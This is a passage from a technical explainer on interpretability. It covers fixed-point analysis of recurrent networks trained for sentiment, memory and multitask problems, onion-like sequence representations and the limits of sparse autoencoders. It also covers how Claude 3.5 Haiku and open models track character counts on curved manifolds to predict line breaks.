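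Stringer and colleagues' theory connects the two kinds of dimension. Suppose the stimuli vary in $d$ independent ways, and small changes in a stimulus cause only small, smooth changes in the response. If the variance of the $n$th component falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}$$

For natural images, $d$ is very large and the limit is close to 1, near the measured value. For striped patterns that vary only in angle, $d = 1$ and the limit is 3. With $\alpha = 3$, the first three components hold about 97% of the variance. The same neurons can therefore look high-dimensional or low-dimensional depending on which images are shown.

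Reaching tasks are closer to the striped patterns than to the natural images, since they involve a few targets and similar arm movements repeated many times. Perich notes that motor cortex also appears higher-dimensional when animals make a wider range of movements. The ten dimensions in Sadtler and colleagues' experiment describe what the population did in one task, so they can't be an estimate of everything it can do. Their evidence that the subspace matters is the difference in learning, which wouldn't follow from a low number of dimensions alone.

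### A null model, then a perturbation

The history of the motor-cortex rotations suggests a reasonable standard for claims that a trajectory reflects computation. Researchers should first compare the trajectory with artificial data that are equally smooth, have the same correlations and, where it matters, activate their units in the same order. If the artificial data don't reproduce its shape, researchers should intervene where the dynamical account and its rivals predict different results, as Oby and colleagues did by asking for a reversed path and Vinograd and colleagues did by pushing activity along the attractor and away from it. The 2012 rotations have passed a demanding version of the comparison, but the interventions since then have mostly tested other trajectories. The evidence for dynamics in motor cortex is therefore strong, but it is less certain that these particular rotations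 generate the reach.

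## Recurrent networks that read sentiment and store sequences

The weights of an artificial recurrent network give the full rule for how its state changes, but a network of 1,000 units can have a million recurrent connections, and reading them individually explains very little. Around 2012, researchers who trained such networks as models of the brain found a way to summarise the rule by its fixed points, the states it leaves unchanged. They later applied this method to networks that read text. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks for most text processing, but the results are still useful because they explain some small networks almost completely, and because later work on the same kind of network produced a clear counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

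### Searching for states that don't move

Running a network until it settles finds only the fixed points that attract nearby states. Running it backwards finds those that repel states in every direction. Neither finds a saddle, which attracts along some directions and repels along others, and saddles often determine which attractor a network ends up in. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this by turning the search into a minimisation. For a network with the rule $dx/dt = F(x)$, they defined

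$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer starts from a state that the network visited during its task and adjusts the state, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling. Many starting points give a collection of fixed points. They also give slow points, where q is tiny but not zero, and which are often just as useful because the state barely moves there during a trial.

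The next step is to linearise the rule at each point, as Mante and colleagues did in their colour and motion network. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show whether small displacements grow (positive real part), shrink (negative) or persist (close to zero). Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2$$

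It has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ \tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.37 \ \text{ and } \ {-1.37}$$

so displacements grow in one direction and shrink in the other, which makes the origin a saddle. At the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so both are attractors. These three points already give the outline of the system's behaviour: a state near the origin will end up at one attractor or the other, depending on which side of the saddle it starts.

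Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers increased the size of a pulse, the network's state came closer to a saddle and finally went past it to a new attractor.

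Three features, one per bit, would perfectly describe the eight resting states but not how strong a pulse has to be to flip a bit, which depends on the saddle points. Two of the fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use, so finding a fixed point doesn't show that the network needs it.

### Adding up the words of a review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this search on networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network separately on 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. One type was a plain recurrent network. The other three, the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate RNN, have learned gates that control how much of the state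 each new word overwrites.

The networks read a review one word at a time, and a linear readout of the final state predicts its sentiment. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in activity. The same reviews produced much higher-dimensional activity in untrained networks, so training had reduced the dimensionality. Without input, the state settled within a few steps. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, lying along a curve aligned with the readout. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve, words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

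These networks advance in steps, so a displacement with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of λ with every word and persists if λ is close to 1. Its time constant, in words, is

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

The slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words each. After 175 words, the length of an average Yelp review, the slowest pattern would retain about 84% of the first word's effect and the next two about 17% each, so long-term memory depends mostly on the slowest pattern.

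If $x$ is a word's input vector and $J$ the matrix that converts it into a push on the state, the word's remaining effect after $k$ more words is approximately

$$\lambda^k\,(\ell\cdot Jx)\;r$$

where $r$ points along the line attractor and $\ell$ is the selection vector. The number $\ell\cdot Jx$ had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was near zero for neutral ones, all along the line. The network is therefore mostly keeping a running total of word scores. A bag-of-words model does the same thing by giving each word a fixed weight and ignoring order. On the IMDB reviews, the bag-of-words model slightly outperformed all four of these networks. On Yelp, it got 93.4% right and the best network, a GRU, got 95.8%.

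Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked how well the linear description predicts the full LSTM. At each word, they used the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point to predict the next state, and were typically off by about 10%. These errors build up over a review, and a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the drop isn't because the task needs nonlinearity. The approximation explains each word's effect on the LSTM but can't replace the network over a whole review.

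The mechanism was similar in nearly every combination of design and data set, although the plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. It also extends to more categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) recounts that networks sorting text into N categories have attractors that form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

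### What "not" does to the next word

A running total of word sentiment can't explain why "not good" is negative. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of Yelp reviews, and their GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. The network was therefore using word order through some mechanism outside the line attractor.

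To isolate it, they invented a tiny language. Five words, like "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", had scores from −2 to 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the next word's score, and another, like "not", flipped the sign of the next four words' scores. They trained networks to output the running total of the scores.

Suppose the total is zero when the trained network reads "not good". "Not" pushes the state off the line attractor, in a direction that doesn't itself count as good or bad, and this changes the effect of the next word. The input vector for "good" is the same as always, but from the displaced state it moves the total to −1 instead of the +1 it would have produced on the line. Once the displacement has faded, the state is back on the line at −1.

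A model with two coordinates can do the same. Let $s$ be the running total and $m$ the displacement from the line, and let a word with score $v$ change the total by

$$\Delta s = v\,(1-2m)$$

Without a modifier, $m=0$ and "good" adds 1. "Not" sets $m=1$, so "good" adds 1 × (1 − 2) = −1. "Extremely" sets $m=-\tfrac12$, so "good" adds 2. The term $-2vm$ is a product of two variables, like the product neuron that solved the exclusive-or problem. A fixed score for "not" could not replace this term, because "not" has to lower the total before "good" and raise it before "bad".

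In the trained network, the displacement lasted as long as the modifier's effect, which was one word for "extremely" and four for "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced each displacement to particular patterns in the linearised dynamics. "Extremely" lost its effect when they removed one fast-fading pattern, and "not" lost its effect when they removed a pair of oscillating patterns.

Real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words in the Yelp data changed the matrix $J$ for the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as did less obvious words like "zero" and "poisoning". A single plane held 96% of the variance in the displacements these words caused, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction of the plane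 and 4.3 in the other. The plane didn't show up in the usual plot of the top two principal components, so someone who looked only at the directions of greatest variance would have missed the mechanism.

When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the network's state at every step, the network still added up word scores, but modifiers no longer affected the result, and accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled text. Removing random directions had almost no effect. They also rebuilt the mechanism by taking a bag-of-words model and adding modifiers whose effects fade, plus extra weight for the beginnings and ends of reviews. This raised the model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.6% to 95.6%, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the GRU. Nearly matching the original with a simple model built from the explanation is much more convincing evidence than a plot.

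### Motifs that several tasks share

A network trained on one task could have dynamics peculiar to that task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained each network on 15 tasks that experimenters commonly give to animals. In MemoryPro, for example, the network receives a direction, waits and responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. A constant input specifies the task.

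During the wait, the network stores the direction on a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points. At first, the ring doesn't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates in state space until the readout can detect it. To test whether two tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task input from one to the other in 20 small steps and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted the points as shared if they moved smoothly without appearing, vanishing or changing stability. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring, and two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of point attractors. The researchers call these reusable pieces *dynamical motifs*. Much larger networks without noise also shared them, so limited capacity wasn't the only reason for sharing.

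Driscoll and colleagues used lesion experiments to connect motifs to units. They grouped units by when their activity varied most, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The ring no longer rotated towards the output, while the fixed points for the earlier stimulus period barely moved. Silencing another group disrupted responses away from a stimulus but left MemoryPro almost unchanged. A Sherringtonian would hope for this result, but it depended on whether units could have negative activity. Motifs lined up with groups of units in networks where they couldn't, but in networks where they could, similar motifs were spread across units, so a search for specialised units would have missed them.

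Motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained a network on other tasks, froze it and then trained only one new input vector for MemoryAnti. The network learned the task quickly if the earlier tasks, even just two, had included both memory and responding in the opposite direction. If none had required responding in the opposite direction, learning was slow and often failed.

The interpolation test can miss connections between motifs, since two that seem separate along one path between inputs might be connected along another. It also relies on fixed points, which may not describe tasks with continuously changing inputs. Some evidence from brains supports a related kind of reuse. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces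 carried the relevant information in more than one of them. This shows shared representations, but not necessarily shared fixed points.

### Sequences stored by size

In all these networks, directions have a fairly stable meaning, even if the dynamics determine what happens along them. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. Even the smallest networks got at least 95% of sequences right.

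The researchers first expected each position to have its own subspace. That held for the largest networks. The smallest seemed to do something else, which a toy model makes clear. It adds each token's vector to the state at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. For the sequence (b, a, b), the state is

$$h = b + 0.4\,a + 0.16\,b = 1.16\,b + 0.4\,a$$

The largest component is b, so the model outputs b and subtracts one unit of it. That leaves 0.4a + 0.16b, so the next output is a. Subtracting 0.4a leaves only 0.16b, so the last output is b. The scale has to shrink by more than half each time, or the later tokens could together outweigh the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

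No linear readout can report whether a is in second place. Suppose one could, and its total exceeded a threshold only in that case. Let $u_a$, $u_b$ and $u_c$ be the amounts it gets from one unit of each token's vector. The sequence (b, a, c) must give a larger total than (a, b, c):

$$u_b + 0.4u_a + 0.16u_c > u_a + 0.4u_b + 0.16u_c$$

which means that $u_b > u_a$. But (c, a, c) must also give a larger total than (c, b, c), which means that $u_a > u_b$. Both can't be true. Adding more directions to make a subspace for second place doesn't help either, because a token's vector points the same way in every position. Any subspace that contains the second token's contribution would contain the same token's contribution from first place too.

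A trained GRU is less regular than the toy model, and its units can shrink at different rates. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested the idea by intervention. To replace one token with another, they added the difference between the two tokens' learned vectors, multiplied by a scale that depended only on position. They compared this with swapping the values in a subspace learned for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. An intervention succeeded if the network then repeated the edited sequence.

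| What the intervention assumes | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Fixing the terms that control the scale, instead of learning them, reduced accuracy to 21%. In 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a nonlinear probe recovered 4%, while a probe that removed tokens one at a time recovered 97%.

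The scale intervention also worked in the largest networks, where the subspace intervention was perfect, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores positions by scale. The networks' gates help explain why both interventions worked. In a 1,024-unit network, different units stopped accepting input at different positions, and each group kept a frozen copy of what it had last received, which gave each position its own subspace. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered at a smaller scale. Because gates close progressively in both networks, a set of scales can roughly imitate the sharper pattern in the larger one.

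Larger networks have room for more directions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot to separate in 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30 token directions. Feedback also matters. Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-unit networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so they couldn't use it to peel off layers. These networks still did the task perfectly, and they learned a code from which a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. Training therefore finds the onion when the network has few dimensions and feedback makes peeling easy.

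This result disproves the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it is weak evidence of how often large models use other representations. Onions suit sequences that a network will recall in order, but they can't give quick access to an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers and newer recurrent models could learn them too, but they tested only GRUs.

### What a sparse autoencoder would have returned

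None of these studies trained a sparse autoencoder on its network's states, but the mechanisms are clear enough to work out roughly what one would have found.

The dictionary would probably do well on the sentiment networks. Its strengths can't be negative, so it would need at least two entries, one for states more positive than average and one for states more negative. Increasing the strength of either would change the predicted sentiment. With enough entries, the dictionary might also find one that was active just after a negator, although such displacements account for so little of the variance that omitting them would barely increase the reconstruction error. The dictionary would list sentiment and negation as the same kind of thing, even though a push along the sentiment direction lasts for hundreds of words and a push along the negation direction lasts for only a few. The negation entry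 would also have almost no effect on the predicted sentiment until another word arrived, and then its effect would depend on that word.

In the 15-task networks, entries for a remembered direction would probably be active in both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, which would correctly suggest reuse. But they wouldn't show that the states form an attractor or that the response signal rotates it.

An onion is more misleading because an autoencoder could reconstruct it almost perfectly. In the toy model, 30 entries, one per token, are enough to rebuild every state. But an entry's strength wouldn't measure how much of a concept was present. For example, a strength of 1.16 for b means that b is in first and third place. People who label entries by their strongest examples would see sequences that start with b, so they might label the entry "starts with b" and dismiss its weaker activity as noise.

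The usual score would also be misleading. In the toy model, each position contributes 0.4² = 0.16 times as much variance as the one before, so the first three positions of a nine-token sequence account for about 99.6% of the total. An autoencoder could lose the other six tokens and still score very well.

One remedy is to change how the autoencoder decomposes the state. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which cites onion representations as a motivation, introduces an autoencoder that picks the best-matching direction, subtracts that component and then searches what is left. On synthetic data, it recovered hierarchical structure that standard designs distorted. If it had a direction for each token, it would recover the tokens of an onion representation in the right order, provided none repeated. For (b, a, b), it would subtract all 1.16 units of b at once and miss the second b.

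### Dictionaries for recurrent memory

Recurrence has returned to language models in designs such as Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, which keep a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with a small transformer, and reports that Mamba groups its features in an architecture-specific way. The two autoencoder dictionaries had different sizes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The autoencoders also read the residual stream rather than the memory that Mamba carries from one token to the next.

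Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built a dictionary for the memory itself. In Gated DeltaNet, the memory is a matrix $S$, and each token updates it by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\mathsf T}$$

The last term stores the content $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, and a later token retrieves it with a query that resembles the key. The gate $\alpha_t$ makes older content fade, and the bracket partly erases what the memory already held under the same key. Young restricted each autoencoder entry to the form of a single write, one vector multiplied by another, whereas an ordinary autoencoder that treated the whole matrix as one long vector might learn entries that blend several writes. With this restriction, one can remove what the model wrote, insert an entry in its place and let the model continue.

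In Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model that uses Gated DeltaNet in some of its layers, the inserted entry kept the output closer to the original than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Random entries did worse than deletion in most cases. Young also derived a formula for how much an added entry will later raise or lower the score of a possible next token:

$$\text{change} \approx (\alpha_{t_0+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\times(\text{match with the query})\times(\text{match with the token})$$

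Like $\lambda^k$ in the sentiment network, the product of gates measures how much of a push remains when the model reads it, but the gates depend on the text. For the eight entries tested, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. This approach combines a dictionary with a rule for what happens to its entries over time, and a list of features for the sentiment network would have lacked that rule.

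Beating deletion is a fairly weak test, though, and the results are uneven. Replacement worked at 88% of positions in a Mamba-2 model, but the formula failed in that model. In a larger Qwen model, replacement was no better than chance at the one place tested. Dictionaries trained from different random starts had similar proportions of each type of entry but shared fewer than 1% of the individual entries, so it is hard to regard any particular entry as one of the model's own parts.

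*DeltaTrace* (2026) traces influence through such memories, assigning credit for an output to earlier tokens by working backwards through every memory update in between, including the gates that control what the model keeps and writes. Such a trace can include cases where one word changes what the network does with another, as "not" does with "good".

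## A language model counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. It explains this computation first with a dictionary of features and an attribution graph, and then with curves and rotations.

### Words that have to fit

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. It receives each token as its number in a list of tokens, which doesn't show how many characters the token contains.

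Suppose lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so eight are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine, including the space before it, so a newline should come first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only four and fits.

To decide whether to break a line, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width (which it can only infer from earlier lines), the difference between them, and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

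### The account in features

The features came from a dictionary of 10 million entries, trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of them respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts that overlaps its neighbours' ranges, and the ranges widen as the count grows. On the word "called", for example, one feature covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covering 45 to 65 are both active. A second family is active on newline tokens and responds to the width of the line that just ended. A third responds to the number of characters remaining.

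In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for token lengths feed the count and width features. These activate a feature for an approaching boundary, which combines with a "say aluminum" feature to activate a late feature that predicts a break. The break feature is active only when the next word is too long for the line, and it influences the output more than any other feature in the graph. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when the next word barely fits.

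Gurnee and colleagues doubt they would have understood the computation without the features. They had begun with probes and patching (copying activations from one run into another) and made little progress. They didn't know to treat count and width separately, or that the model represents width only at newlines. Dozens of the features, however, seemed vaguely related to newlines at first, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured their activity on the re-wrapped text.

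### One coordinate in six dimensions

The model represents the character count along a curve with an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. The averages form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that a single direction represents the count.

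The researchers then rebuilt the states from the ten count features alone and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. For most counts, only two or three features are active, and the state lies between their directions.

A straight line would be a poor way to store the character count. If neighbouring counts have to be a distance δ apart to be told apart despite noise, the 150th is 149δ from the first, so the model would need some very long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid long vectors but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart without long vectors.

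The bending has a side effect. Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of nearby counts and be unrelated to the rest. If the counts formed a closed loop of N steps, the similarity between two of them would depend only on the gap g between them, and one could write it as a sum of waves:

$$s(g) = a_0 + a_1\cos\varphi + a_2\cos 2\varphi + \dots, \qquad \varphi = \frac{2\pi g}{N}$$

The constant takes one dimension and each wave takes two. The best approximation in a small space keeps the largest terms and drops the others. With five dimensions, that leaves the constant and two waves. If the ideal similarity has a narrow peak, the waves have nearly equal weights, and

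$$s \approx \tfrac{1}{5}\,(1 + 2\cos\varphi + 2\cos 2\varphi)$$

This similarity equals 1 for identical counts, drops to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the far side of the loop. Counts that should be unrelated are therefore slightly opposed or slightly alike, depending on the gap between them. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a form of what the superposition literature calls interference, and found it in the average states, the probes and the feature directions.

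They describe such rippled curves as optimal, but the derivation assumes a closed loop with evenly spaced points. Neither assumption holds exactly here, because a line of text has a beginning and Haiku's features get wider along it. The approximation is still close, since the waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number.

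### Several heads build the curve

Attention builds most of this curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, affect the count four times as much as the MLPs do. One head in the first layer attends to the previous newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. A token averages about four characters, so while the head attends only to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline entirely, it writes a much larger estimate. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

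Other heads switch at different distances. Each first-layer head moves the state along a nearly straight ray, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

### Turning one curve against another

To find the end of the line, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at the last newline. An attention head makes comparisons like this by multiplying each state by a matrix and taking a dot product:

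$$\text{score} = (W_Q h_{\text{current}})\cdot(W_K h_{\text{earlier}})$$

A higher score means that the head takes more information from the earlier token. If count and width were each a single number on a line, the score would be proportional to their product, which grows with the count and has no peak near the boundary. If they are represented on a circle instead, the score can peak near the boundary.

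Let each character be worth 6 degrees, so that 60 characters make a full turn. A count $i$ is the point at angle $6i$, and a width $k$ is the point at angle $6k$. Suppose the head turns every count forward by 30 degrees before taking the dot product:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos 30° & -\sin 30°\\ \sin 30° & \cos 30°\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{score} = \cos\big(6°\,(k-i-5)\big)$$

A line width of 50 is at 300 degrees. A count of 45 starts at 270 degrees, and the matrix rotates it to 300, so it scores 1. A count of 20 starts at 120 degrees, and the matrix rotates it to 150, so it scores −0.87. With a width of 40, the score peaks at a count of 35, so the same matrix detects "five characters left" for any width.

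One such head can't tell which side of its peak it is on. A second head that turns counts by 90 degrees, and so peaks at 15 characters left, resolves this:

| Characters left | Head turning by 30° | Head turning by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Haiku's heads work much like this, but on curves with more dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues report that in the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After the matrices of what they call a boundary head transform these directions, the highest cosine is close to 1, and each count aligns best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

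Boundary heads come in sets of about three, and each head in a set has a different offset. A single head would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Together, their outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, with the values from 0 to 40 characters left spread out fairly evenly.

### Comparing the space left with the next word

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token as almost straight curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If one axis is the space left and the other is the token's length, the cases where the token is too long to fit all lie on one side of a diagonal. A single linear readout can then determine whether to break the line, much as the right arrangement of prefrontal states made exclusive-or easy to read out.

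Gurnee and colleagues derived a separating plane from the average states and tested it on real text. It ranked places that needed a newline above places that didn't 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word. They think the plane is only part of the mechanism, since words can span several tokens.

### Changing the count and misleading it

Several experiments show that the model uses these subspaces. Removing the count subspace from one early layer greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size made little difference. The researchers also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average state for the true count of 42 and added the average state for another count. Changing only the six dimensions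 of the count subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar swap for the number of characters remaining also worked.

The researchers also looked for text that would disrupt the count. Some counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend instead to "@@" in files that record changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting there. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction got worse.

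To check that this wasn't just the effect of odd characters, they tried 180 two-character strings. A newline usually remained the most likely prediction. The few strings that seriously disrupted this prediction were mostly code-related or delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much the strings drew the heads' attention away.

This is good evidence that the researchers had found the right heads and understood what those heads treat as the start of a line. It doesn't favour the curve over the features, because both accounts use the same heads. The swaps don't favour the curve either, because moving the state from one count to another along the curve is the same change as turning some count features down and others up.

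### The count in other models

The original experiments used a closed model, but later work found similar structure in open ones. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several model families. GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7% of the newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8% and the Gemma 2 models between 71% and 78%. Training data therefore probably matters more than size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first three principal components held 97% of the variance between average states, so the curve mostly fits in fewer dimensions than Haiku's. Features from public sparse autoencoders spanned nearly the same curve.

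T-Tech also fitted the speed at which the state turns in the plane of the first two principal components. In the stronger models, a full turn took about 155 characters, close to the line width. That match is weak evidence on its own, because the phantom oscillations that PCA finds in any slow drift would give a fitted period of roughly 170 to 185 characters over the same range. GPT-2, which is bad at the task, gave 177. As in the motor cortex dispute, interventions are better evidence.

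In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B broke lines much less accurately when they removed the three main dimensions of its representation of the character count at layer 5. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained the model to move its internal states towards an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

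Most of this improvement came from changes outside the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or states from later layers, recovered much of the gain. The helix was a good target for training, and the removal experiment shows that the model needs it, but a cleaner helix alone isn't enough to make the model count better.

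Models also seem to use this comparison between curves for other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. The combined activity of three heads in layer 18 rose as the sentence approached its target length. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the model stored that length at the end of each string, and replacing the states there changed the model's prediction of the next string's length. The heads' vectors for position and target length lay on aligned curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

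To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where these heads' output resembled their output at the end of a sentence. They found such places near the ends of tweets, haiku lines, table cells and cryptographic hashes. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the evidence for reuse is strongest for the sentences and the strings.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

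### Whether features and curves are equivalent

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. There is a simple argument for this. Any smooth curve is close to a chain of short straight segments, so enough features can tile it. If n features sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, and the dictionary rebuilds each state by mixing the two nearest, the rebuilt state is off by at most

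$$1-\cos(180°/n)$$

That is 29% of the radius for four features, 5% for ten and about 1% for twenty.

Chris Olah made a related argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Each point on a curved feature defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so one can treat the whole curve as an infinite collection of ordinary features. On this view, a curve is the more natural description if the states between two features have intermediate meanings. For example, if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. The character count meets this condition because mixtures of neighbouring features represent the counts between them.

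I think the argument is right about states but weaker about explanations. Features can tile any curve, so a successful tiling reveals little about the curve's shape, which the boundary heads depend on. Their method requires a matrix that slides the whole curve along itself. Such a matrix exists for a circle and for a curve made of waves like those in the ringing formula, but, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, not for most highly bent curves. Ten overlapping features could tile either kind of curve, and their activity profiles could look identical.

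A list of feature names and activations leaves out the angles between the features' directions, which show the ringing and the order of the features. The dictionary does contain this information. A researcher with all the directions, all the activations and the attention heads' matrices could calculate everything the geometric account predicts, to within the dictionary's reconstruction error.

The geometric account also describes the boundary head more briefly. If ten features tile the count circle from the earlier example and ten more tile the width circle, describing the head in terms of features takes 100 numbers, one for each pairing of a count feature with a width feature. The geometric account needs one angle, and it explains why the 100 numbers form a pattern and why the head works for widths between the features' peaks. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description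 a complexity tax. After they found one boundary head, the geometry also helped them correctly predict others, because a single head's output couldn't bend enough.

Features give a shorter description of other parts of the task. The geometric account has no curve for "aluminum", and the researchers relied on features alone for the parts of the computation that concern meaning. Drawing a curve also requires a known variable, such as the character count used to sort tokens, and few concepts have a numerical value like this.

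Features can also show things that the averaged curve hides. Three of Haiku's features are active at about the same counts, from 20 to 45 characters. One responds at every line width, one responds more strongly on long lines, and one responds more strongly near the boundary. This resembles the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons. The researchers drew the count curve by averaging over all line widths, which removes such combinations of count and line width.

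### Reading one feature at a time

Reading the features separately loses much of what makes them a good description. For example, a feature whose activity peaks at 45 characters is at half strength at one count below 45 and at another above it, and a reader needs the neighbouring features to tell which count is right. The tokens that activate it most strongly would be from the middle of lines, in texts with no common subject. T-Tech found that automatic labels for such features often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position.

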